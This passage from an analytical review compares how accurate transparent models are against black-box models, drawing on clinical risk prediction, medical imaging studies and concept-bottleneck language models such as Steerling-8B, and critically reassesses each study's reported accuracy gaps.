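The refitted score is less impressive when judged by actual falls. Of the 498 admissions in which a patient fell, it placed 249 in its highest category, compared with 183 for the current tool. But it also placed 24% of all other admissions there, compared with 13% for the current tool. Its highest category contained about 5,900 more admissions, and the 66 additional admissions with falls were equal to 1.1% of that increase, hardly more than the 0.9% rate among all admissions. Falls are an imperfect test too, because precautions prevent some of them, just as intensive care had prevented deaths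 among asthmatics. Neither set of labels can show which model best identifies the patients who would fall without help.

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also argue that their score is more robust because its weights changed less than XGBoost's SHAP scores when they varied the definition of high risk. Across those definitions, no weight varied by more than 2.9 percentage points, while one SHAP score varied by 24. This is evidence that the score's explanation is more stable, but it doesn't show that its predictions are more stable.

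### Kidneys for transplant

Many kidneys recovered from dead donors in American hospitals are never transplanted. Each kidney is offered to patients in order of priority, and one that many patients refuse may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, predict whether someone will accept a kidney within 100 offers. If that is unlikely, the organisation handling the kidney could offer it out of sequence, but this would pass over patients with higher priority.

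Their system uses two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules that an algorithm extracted from a random forest. For each kidney, each model gives a range for the probability of early acceptance. A model recommends an action only if its whole range lies above or below two thirds. The system follows any recommendation that the other model does not contradict, and it refers all other kidneys to a person. The study used XGBoost in place of that person.

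On 21,574 test kidneys, XGBoost was right about 81.5% and the readable system about 80.2%, a gap that the paper rounds to 0.014. This is a gap in accuracy, not AUC, so it has a direct meaning of about 14 more wrong predictions per 1,000 kidneys. It was very unevenly spread:

| Recommendation | Share of kidneys | Readable system | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
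| Only the tree recommends | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set recommends | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Referred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

Where both models agreed, readability barely worsened performance. Pollack and colleagues calculated a weighted error score that counts a missed hard-to-place kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the sequence. By this measure the readable system was 9.1% worse overall, and about two thirds of the difference came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model made a recommendation.

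This suggests that combining the two kinds of model is a better design than using one for every case. If the system also referred the kidneys with a single recommendation, rules would still decide nearly four fifths of cases, and the accuracy gap would shrink to about 0.003. But people would have more referrals to review, or a black box would decide more cases. The overall accuracy of 80.2% includes XGBoost's decisions on the referred kidneys, so it doesn't measure a fully readable system.

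The gap is large enough to matter in absolute terms. Among 2,738 test kidneys of reasonable quality that hospitals had discarded, the readable system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, which is 159 more. Each of those additional kidneys might have gone to a patient, although flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept it.

These labels also record past decisions, which may have been wrong. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent to compare the system's 113 rules with medical research. It proposed reversing the recommendations of eight rules, six of them concerning donors with acute kidney injury. Hospitals have often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that these kidneys do not necessarily do worse than others after transplant. If those studies are right, a model that predicts refusals perfectly would repeat the hospitals' mistake.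 The agent's review was exploratory, and doctors would have to confirm it. The review was feasible only because there were 113 rules to read.

### Heart failure and heart disease

A study of heart failure after surgery found a much larger advantage for a black box. Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients*, developed models on 757 patients from three Chinese hospitals and tested them on 805 patients from three others. On the second group, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.92 and logistic regression had 0.862 (95% interval 0.806 to 0.918). By the bell-curve calculation above, XGBoost would catch about 11 more of the 91 cases expected in 1,000 such patients.

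The evidence for a gap of this size is weak. Du and colleagues give no confidence interval for XGBoost's external result. With 73 cases of heart failure in the external group, the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.88 to 0.96, which overlaps with the one for logistic regression. The development data contained only 66 cases. The paper also reports two AUCs for its random forest, 0.742 and 0.918, so its numbers need checking.

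Even if the gap is real, transparency may not be the cause. Both models used nine two-level predictors, such as diabetes or no diabetes, which allow only 512 different kinds of patient. According to the reported settings, the winning XGBoost model has five trees, each at most four questions deep, so it could be printed on a page or two. The result suggests that risk factors combine in ways that a plain weighted sum misses. Du and colleagues did not try an additive model with a few pairwise terms or a single small tree, either of which might have captured these combinations.

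In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2025) used the health records of about 1.04 million people in Maine to predict who would develop coronary heart disease within a year. On the following year's records, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 (interval 0.869 to 0.873). A combination of several algorithms reached 0.888, but the researchers attribute this figure to XGBoost in the abstract.

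Zhang and colleagues found that LASSO performed comparably to XGBoost, but they chose XGBoost as their final model. They reasoned that it handles non-linear effects, missing values and outliers better, and that SHAP can explain its individual predictions. The last reason is odd, because LASSO is a weighted sum, so each feature's contribution is visible without SHAP. The handling of missing values also mattered little, since they had already replaced every missing laboratory result with "normal".

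Rudin's rule would favour LASSO here, but a hospital would gain less than it might expect. The final XGBoost model used 229 features, and a LASSO with a similar number would show exactly how it makes predictions but would be hardly readable. The study is still a good example of how having SHAP available can lead people to choose a black box that isn't clearly more accurate.

### Systematic reviews

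Either side can easily pick single studies that support it. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. The review contains 282 comparisons of AUC.

Christodoulou and colleagues checked each comparison for five possible sources of bias, such as giving the two methods different predictors or testing a model on patients who had already influenced its settings. In 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was 0.00 on the logit(AUC) scale (interval −0.18 to 0.18). In the 137 with a high risk, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 (interval 0.20 to 0.47).

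The logit scale stretches differences near 1, where an AUC has little room to rise:

$$\text{logit(AUC)} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1 - \text{AUC}}$$

An AUC of 0.75 means that the model ranks three pairs correctly for each one it gets wrong. Adding 0.34 on the logit scale multiplies this ratio by 1.4, to 4.2, which raises the AUC to 0.81. The same addition raises an AUC of 0.90 only to 0.93.

Machine learning's advantage therefore appeared in the least trustworthy comparisons. A likely reason is that flexible models gain more from a flawed test. For example, if information about the test patients leaks into training, a model that can memorise details will benefit more than a weighted sum. However, the biased and unbiased comparisons may also have differed in other ways, such as the diseases they covered.

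The review's finding of "no difference" is also less precise than it sounds. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the interval of ±0.18 is consistent with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.78 for machine learning. The review rules out a large average advantage for machine learning in such studies, but not an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03, which is as large as most of the gaps in the individual studies above. There can also be real differences for particular diseases even when the average difference is near zero.

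Later reviews of narrower topics are compatible with this. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies and found an AUC of 0.75 for logistic regression (0.70 to 0.80) and 0.76 for machine learning (0.70 to 0.82). The difference in logit(AUC) was 0.13, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.37. The review used the best machine-learning model from each study, which favours machine learning because the best result among several models is usually partly due to luck.

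*Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* covers 59 studies of coronary intervention, in which doctors widen a blocked heart artery. Its pooled AUCs are:

| Outcome | Machine learning | Logistic regression or risk score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.149 |
| Later death | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.178 |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.261 |
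| Acute kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.373 |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.406 |

Machine learning is ahead on all five outcomes by 0.04 to 0.10, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The review's conclusion that the methods perform comparably is too strong, because gaps of that size would matter to patients if they were real. The review also made a real difference harder to detect by pooling the results for each kind of model separately before comparing them, even though both kinds were tested on the same patients in each study.

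There are still good reasons to doubt these gaps. Between 69% and 93% of the studies had a high risk of bias, depending on the outcome. Many gave machine learning more features, or compared it with an old risk score from another population. For later deaths, machine learning's lead was 0.06 when the features differed and 0.03 when they were similar. But for deaths within a year, the lead was 0.06 even with similar features, so unequal features cannot explain all of it.

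The accuracy ranking of two models can reverse when they are tested on new patients. The review cites a validation study in which PRAISE, a machine-learning score, had an AUC of 0.75, while the conventional GRACE 2.0 score had 0.81. PRAISE also overestimated the risk of death. Studies rarely check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In the review by Christodoulou and colleagues, 79% of studies did not address it, and in the obesity review none assessed it.

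### Logistic regression as a stand-in for transparent models

All three reviews compare logistic regression with machine learning, but some machine-learning models are transparent, so the reviews don't directly compare transparent models with black boxes. The most common machine-learning method in the studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed was a single decision tree, used in 30 of the 71, and trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods. Including trees lowers the machine-learning average and makes black boxes look less accurate than they are.

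Other features of the reviews make transparent models look weaker. Christodoulou and colleagues left additive models out of both the machine learning and the transparent sides of their comparison. In the readmission data, logistic regression trailed boosted trees by 0.031, but the additive model tied with them. A review that compared only logistic regression with boosted trees would have shown a loss of accuracy that the additive model avoids.

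Researchers also tend to use logistic regression in its plainest form. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly looked for curved relationships, and 63 did not mention whether they considered interactions between predictors. A model with a few sensible curves and interactions would still be readable and would probably be more accurate. Every review also counts a model with hundreds of predictors as logistic regression, though no doctor could follow it. The first problem can understate the accuracy of transparent models and the second can overstate it, so the reviews cannot give a reliable estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

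The choice among transparent models matters, and there may be no good way to make it in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets from many fields. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently among the best at predicting quantities. But the rankings were not stable for tasks with two possible outcomes, such as predicting death or survival, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

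Most of the clinical tasks here are of the second kind. A hospital that tries one transparent method and finds it worse than XGBoost has therefore learned little about how much accuracy it would lose by requiring transparency. It should try several methods and choose among them using a separate set of validation patients, so that the choice doesn't inflate the final result. This takes more computing time. Billa and colleagues found that methods searching for very small models train much more slowly.

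### Unfamiliar patients and newer black boxes

Most comparisons test models on patients much like those in the training data, but additive models may have an advantage when the patients differ. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model from smooth curves, with terms for pairs of features. It ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 tables. They then cut regions out of the training data for 40 tasks, so that the test cases fell in the gaps. The additive model's performance dropped less than that of LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

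The result makes sense because a smooth curve can bridge a gap in the data, while a tree predicts a constant until its next split. It might apply to a hospital that has few patients of a certain age. But none of the 40 tasks involved choosing between classes, as most clinical predictions do, and Dimitriadis and colleagues did not test what happens when a misleading correlation disappears, as when a pneumonia network can no longer recognise the hospital. The accuracy of their model is also not evidence about models that a doctor could read, because the model includes every pair of features. With the 46 features of the pneumonia data, that would be 1,035 surfaces, whereas the model that Caruana and colleagues examined had ten.

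Newer black boxes include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. To make a prediction for a new patient, the network takes in the hospital's labelled records and the new patient's record, then outputs a probability without further training. The process does not produce a formula for the hospital's data that a doctor could inspect.

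Tabular foundation models could weaken the argument that a transparency constraint improves accuracy when there are few patients, as is common in medicine. Training on many other tables might keep a flexible model from fitting noise, just as a constraint can. The clinical comparisons above mostly used boosted trees or random forests as the strongest black box, and none of the individual studies included a tabular foundation model. Their results may therefore understate how much less accurate transparent models are than the best black box now available. A hospital that wants to apply Rudin's rule today should include a tabular foundation model in the comparison, give every model the same variables, test them all on the same outside patients, and check each model's calibration.

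## Accuracy comparisons on medical images

Patient records have named columns such as age and bilirubin, but a single pixel means nothing to a reader. On images, the transparency constraint therefore has to apply to something the network computes from the pixels, either image parts that it learns to compare or named findings such as bone spurs. Experts usually have to label the findings in the training images. Accuracy can then suffer in new ways if the list of findings omits something the image shows or the network detects the listed findings poorly.

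### Breast cancer risk

Mirai is a black-box network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a screening mammogram, which has two images of each breast. Its front end turns each image into a grid of numerical features, and a transformer combines the four grids into a prediction. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) gave Mirai examinations in which the two breasts were mirror images. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention, so its predictions must depend heavily on differences between left and right.

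The researchers, including Rudin, used this finding to build a simpler model. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's front end and drops the transformer. It compares the features of the left and right breasts at many locations, finds the small window where they differ most, and averages the differences from the two views to get a risk score. The software can draw that window on the mammogram, and unlike a saliency map, the drawing shows a step of the actual calculation.

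The study covered 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients. The AUCs come from a group of 16,314 patients kept apart from the training data, and fewer of them had enough follow-up for the longer predictions:

| Cancer within | Patients | AsymMirai (95% interval) | Mirai (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16,314 | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) |
| Three years | 8,408 | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) |
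| Five years | 5,419 | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |

The intervals overlap, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models scored the same patients, and a test that accounts for this gave p-values of 0.002 at one year and below 0.001 at five years.

It is generous to say that left-right difference "approximated" Mirai's predictive power, as Donnelly and colleagues conclude, or that AsymMirai is almost as good, as the press release, RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer* (2024), describes it. Suppose a clinic sets the cutoff so that 20% of the women who stay free of cancer get a false alarm. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, Mirai would flag about 48 of every 100 women who develop cancer within five years, and AsymMirai about 40. It would be fairer to say that left-right difference accounts for most of Mirai's ability to rank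 patients. The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so they share only about half their variation and will often disagree about individual women.

The loss also varied by group, and at five years it was 0.07 among African American women, 0.04 among white women and 0.01 among women under 50.

The paper also reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients whose AsymMirai window stayed in nearly the same place between examinations. This is weak evidence that AsymMirai can match Mirai, because only five of the 549 women in the wider group with such stable windows developed cancer.

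The front end is as opaque in AsymMirai as in Mirai. A radiologist can see where the breasts differ and by how much, but not which property of the tissue the features measure. The window can still help a radiologist catch mistakes. AsymMirai gave one woman with implants a moderate score because one image left out her right implant, and a radiologist who saw the window could have discounted the score. Mirai correctly ranked this woman as low-risk. But it gave high scores to two other women who did not develop cancer, one with a badly positioned image and one with benign calcifications, and nothing in its output would have warned a doctor.

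Keeping the front end also requires training the black box first. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Mirai and AsymMirai on a newer network trained to match mammograms with radiologists' reports. Their software can highlight the sentences in a report that correspond to the visual cues behind a prediction. These sentences offer a description of what the front end detects, but its accuracy needs testing, as with any other explanation of an opaque component.

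### Knee X-rays and breast lesions

Two older experiments found little or no loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck network to rate the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.418 with joint or sequential training and 0.435 with independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequential version needed only a quarter of the data to do about as well as the ordinary network.

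However, the bottleneck model had also learned from radiologists' grades for ten findings. When Koh and colleagues gave an ordinary network the same grades as an extra training task, without requiring it to base its predictions on them, its error fell to 0.425. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the additional labels rather than the bottleneck, which did not reduce accuracy here.

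Arthritis grading is also an unusually favourable task. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the list is close to complete by definition, and few medical outcomes are tied so closely to a checklist. Radiologists had graded most of the findings only in participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers recorded those findings as absent in everyone else. The labels for the findings therefore already contained part of the diagnosis.

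Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted the prototype network to breast lesions. Their network compares the edge of a lesion with training examples of three kinds of edge: sharply defined, indistinct and spiky. A short formula then converts the three edge scores into a probability of cancer. The AUCs were:

| Task | Prototype network | Black box (VGG-16) | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
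| Type of edge | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | – |
| Cancer | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

The prototype network matched the black box at classifying lesion edges, the task its examples described, but scored 0.03 lower at predicting cancer. A loss there would make sense because the cancer formula receives only the three edge scores, while the black box can use the lesion's shape or the density of the surrounding tissue. Barnett and colleagues point out that density could also reveal the patient's age, which predicts cancer but isn't a property of the lesion.

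The study had only 78 test images for lesion edges and 75 for cancer, too few to detect a moderate difference in either direction. The researchers also left out 620 of their 1,136 images, mostly because the edge of the lesion was obscured, so the results don't apply to many lesions a radiologist sees. They used the black box's accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training it, which favours the black box in the edge comparison.

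### Chest X-rays and skin images

More recent designs combine named findings with visual examples. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) give each finding, such as fluid in the lung, about 100 example patches. The network scores a new image by how closely any part of it resembles each patch, and predicts the disease from those scores. A doctor can see the name of the finding and an example of it, so they don't have to guess what a prototype stands for.

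The comparisons use the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most cases of a disease and raises few false alarms. On a tuberculosis dataset, the new network scored 94.4, compared with 88.6 for a jointly trained concept bottleneck and 94.1 for the best earlier prototype network. On a second set of chest X-rays, it scored 54.6 and the bottleneck scored 50.1. The gap between these two models was largest on skin images, where the new network scored 71.5 and the bottleneck 45.5. Both used the same four skin findings, but the bottleneck had to compress the image into four numbers, while the new network could use 400 similarity scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from information that the four names don't describe, which is the leakage problem discussed earlier.

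These comparisons included only transparent models. The results show progress among transparent designs, but without a black-box baseline they can't show how much the transparency constraint reduces accuracy.

Huy and colleagues also asked a doctor to review the 1,400 example patches for tuberculosis and remove any that seemed to be shortcuts. The doctor removed 14, which lowered the F1 score slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0. But the point that contributed most to a tuberculosis prediction now fell inside the diseased area 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%. The researchers suggest that the original model's higher score could have come from shortcuts. If so, a hospital should be glad to lose the 0.4 points, just as it should be glad to lose the accuracy that the pneumonia model gained from its asthma rule.

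Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, do include a black box. Their network detects 11 findings, and a radiologist specified which diseases can cause each one. For a patient with a given set of diseases, the model assumes

$$P(\text{finding}) = 1 - (1-\lambda)\prod_{\text{diseases present}} (1-\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that a disease produces the finding and $\lambda$ is the chance that something else does. Suppose pneumonia produces opacities in 60% of patients, heart failure in 30% and other causes in 10%. A patient with both diseases lacks opacities only if all three causes fail to produce them, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%. The model then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the findings to the diseases. If the radiologist said that a disease does not cause a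 finding, training cannot add that link.

On a public database of chest X-rays, the AUCs averaged over six diagnostic labels were:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Findings with the radiologist's links | 0.797 |
| Findings with links learned from data | 0.763 |
| Findings with a decision tree | 0.736 |
| Black box (InceptionV3) | 0.683 |

The top three models use the same network to detect findings, so the comparison between them is fair and gives good evidence that the radiologist's knowledge helped. Without that knowledge, the model learned a strong link from a collapsed lung to the finding "unremarkable", which makes no medical sense.

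The black box's deficit of 0.11 suggests a difference in training. It has the same basic design as the network that detects the findings, and a flexible network could learn similar intermediate steps. But the transparent models learned from labels for 11 findings as well as for the diseases, while the black box learned only from the disease labels. Rafferty and colleagues also extracted both sets of labels from the same written reports, and one of the "findings" is infection, which is close to a diagnosis of pneumonia. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on both sets of labels without a bottleneck, like the additional network in the knee experiment.

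### The list of findings and the price of labels

The cleanest way to measure how a transparency constraint affects accuracy is to compare one system with and without it. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* with a system that represents a CT scan by its similarity to 376,194 short observations taken from radiology reports. They used this representation to predict 221 diagnoses in patients' records, with an average AUC of 0.709, compared with 0.662 for CT-CLIP, an existing network trained on scans and reports.

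Many of the predictions relied on observations that had little to do with the disease. A phrase about calcified arteries was the top-ranked observation for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcified arteries are common in older patients, so the phrase may partly stand in for age. For 86 diagnoses, the researchers then restricted the system to observations that clinicians had specified as relevant. This raised the average AUC from 0.741 to 0.751.

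That comparison does not include the other 135 diagnoses. A chest scan may contain no direct evidence of depression, so a model restricted to relevant findings would have nothing to use. Whether its lower AUC should count as a drawback depends on the model's purpose, as with the asthma rule.

Good labels matter as well as a complete list. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the outcome depends on the image only through the concepts. For large samples, they compared how much error each model adds by learning from limited data:

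$$\frac{\text{added error with bottleneck}}{\text{added error without}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $r$ is the noise in the concepts divided by the noise in the outcome. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concepts a quarter as noisy as the outcome, a model with the bottleneck adds at most about a fifth as much error as a model without one. If the concepts are four times as noisy as the outcome, the limit rises to four fifths. The formula assumes that the list of concepts is complete, so it leaves out error from missing concepts.

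To keep the cost of labels down, Barnett and colleagues asked a radiologist to mark the exact edge of the lesion on only 30 images, and penalised the network for matching prototypes outside it. In their design, 6% of the most strongly matching area lay outside the lesion, compared with about half in the original prototype design. Extracting findings from existing reports is cheaper still, but a report contains only what its author thought worth writing down. Koh and colleagues suggest comparing the cost of labels with the cost of adding patients. If a new training example requires an invasive test, paying a doctor to label the images a hospital already has may be better value.

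### Weak baselines and other hospitals

A bottleneck can score higher than a black box even when neither is accurate enough to be very useful. In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) predicted whether lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan, were cancerous. They used two large pretrained networks to estimate eight findings, such as spiky edges, and combined these with the nodule's size in an additive formula. On 2,487 nodules from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the two bottlenecks had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73, while black-box classifiers built on the same networks had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.67.

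The bottlenecks' large advantage may come from the nodule's size, which they received as a separate input and the black boxes did not. Size alone had an AUC of 0.73. Adding the findings did not measurably improve on this, perhaps because the networks estimated them so poorly. The best estimate explained only 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings, and the estimates for calcification and roundness explained almost none. Tushar and colleagues report the size comparison themselves and plan to test black boxes that also receive the size. Without that test, the study provides little evidence of how the transparency constraint affects accuracy.

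On test images from the training source, both bottlenecks and size alone had AUCs of 0.86. The drop to about 0.73 at the other hospital is larger than any loss from transparency in the mammography studies. Comparing models at a single hospital can also exaggerate the loss from transparency, because a black box may use local shortcuts that a bottleneck cannot easily use. Wu and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, barely above chance, after the researchers matched patients on personal details and hospital procedures.

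Koh and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem with bird photographs. They gave each species its own kind of background in the training photographs, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test photographs. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck, although the ordinary network had been more accurate on normal photographs. A concept such as wing colour occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues warn that the bottleneck might not have this advantage with other concepts or other changes to the images.

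There is less evidence that this advantage carries over to medicine. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) found that a concept bottleneck for ultrasound matched the accuracy of its black-box baseline on familiar images and performed about as well as the baseline on a harder set of unfamiliar ones. This is a good result for transparency, but it does not show an accuracy advantage. Letting doctors correct the concepts may not close the gap between hospitals either. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that such corrections do not consistently improve performance on medical images that differ from the training data.

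## Training runs of language models with transparency constraints

Koh and colleagues could give their knee network ten named findings because radiologists use those findings to grade arthritis. No comparable list exists for general text. A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The right token may depend on medicine, grammar, computer code or the plot of a novel. A readable language model therefore needs either an enormous list of concepts or a constraint that doesn't require named concepts.

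The company Guide Labs trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tens of thousands of named concepts, and it performs somewhat worse than most models of its size. OpenAI trained small models in which nearly every weight is zero, and these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Much of the large difference between these penalties probably comes from how much of the network each constraint makes interpretable.

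### The range of designs

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys five families of design. The first makes the network's operations readable, for example by putting a learned curve on each connection, but such networks become slow and unstable as they grow. The second ties internal variables to named concepts and may lose information those concepts don't cover. The third splits the model's internal representation into independent parts, which is hard to enforce without a lot of labelling. The fourth divides the network into modules, and the fifth pushes most of its connections towards zero. Both can make training harder.

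The survey counts a design as transparent if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the output. This requirement is weak enough that a mixture-of-experts model meets it by sending each token to a few of its many sub-networks. A reader can see which sub-networks handled a token, but each one is an ordinary opaque network. The survey also includes models that let some information bypass the named concepts, a compromise Guide Labs also made, and describes this as giving up some faithfulness for capability.

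### Steerling-8B

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the Guide Labs model, Steerling-8B, and argue that the penalty for transparency need not increase as models grow. They sell this approach through Clarity, a product that runs on Steerling-8B, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. They also know the weaknesses of post-hoc methods well. The team includes Madsen, who trained language models on masked text to test attributions, and Adebayo, who randomised the weights of image networks.

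They define inherent interpretability by five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters an input or a variable |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for alterations of that sort |
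| Interpretation | The description of each variable is true of what the variable encodes |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest |

The conditions separate two problems that can be confused under the word "faithful." A model with leakage can satisfy agreement, because its explanation predicts exactly what happens when someone changes a variable, but violate interpretation, because its name for that variable leaves out some of the information the variable carries. The designer chooses the tolerance and the share, so a model can meet the definition with a generous tolerance or a low share. The definition also applies only to particular questions, such as which concepts raised a token's score. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that a person can understand the whole network.

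A language model supplied the concept names because there was too much text to label by hand. It attached about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. The researchers grouped the tags by meaning, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. About 38% of them concern science and 8% medicine. A smaller model then labelled the entire training corpus.

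People found most of these names reasonable. In a blind test on 34 concepts, they saw words typical of passages with a given concept and rated how well various names fitted. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. But when people saw the words for 100 concepts without any name, they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in only 55% of their responses. The study tested the names against passages of text, so it can't show that the variables inside the trained model match those names.

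Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer as opaque as any other. For each position in the text, it produces a long list of numbers, and an ordinary model would compute the token scores directly from that list. Steerling-8B first rewrites the list as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. The final step is linear, so the score of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

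Here $k_i$ is how strongly named concept $i$ is present, $K_i$ is the list of numbers representing it, and $W_y$ holds the final step's weights for the token. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ do the same for the unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. For the token "insulin", a concept for diabetes might contribute 0.6, a concept for patient education 0.2, the unnamed concepts 2.7 and the residual 0.5, which add up to a score of 4.0. The sum is exact, but it shows only how the concepts produced the score, not how the transformer determined which concepts were present.

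The model has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and it learns the unnamed ones during training. The objective rewards predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts, fitting the unnamed concepts to whatever the named ones miss, and keeping the two groups statistically independent. As the main safeguard against leakage, the researchers replaced the model's concept estimates with the correct labels, at first every time and then about half the time. They phased this out over the last part of training because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use.

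Steerling-8B also learned to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, which makes it a diffusion language model. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, all hidden at first. As in Madsen's earlier work, the model is trained on inputs with missing words, so removing a word is a fair test of its importance. The built-in input attributions, however, use integrated gradients, with the hidden token as the reference input. This method follows a path of numerical blends from the hidden token to the real word. Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the states along this path, but the training they describe covers only its two ends.

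### The scaling experiment

To find out whether the concept layer makes models worse, the team trained many small ones in four families: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each family they set four computing budgets, spread over about three orders of magnitude. At each budget they tried four to six model sizes, giving the larger models less text, and found the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve to the four results:

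$$\text{lowest loss} = a \times \text{compute}^{\alpha}$$

A more negative exponent $\alpha$ means that loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate formula estimated the floor, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The 90% intervals are in brackets:

| Family | Exponent $\alpha$ | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
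| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer causes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. But the offset is a difference between exponents, so the gap in loss keeps changing as compute increases. For next-token models, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 13% without concepts and by 15% with them. If these rates held, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

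A more likely explanation is that the smallest concept models start with a handicap. The library is the same size in every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The small models do badly because they have little capacity left for anything else, and the curve looks steep because this handicap fades as models grow. The researchers point this out. The experiment therefore can't show how much the concept layer still hurts performance once the handicap is gone, which is what a developer of large models needs to know. The concept layer's share would also stop shrinking if larger models came with larger libraries, and the team hopes to reach millions of concepts.

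The fitted floors are another reason for caution, because four budgets are too few to determine where the curves level off. Part of the floor is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no design can remove, yet adding concepts appears to lower the fitted floor by about a third for next-token models. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval for the floor runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

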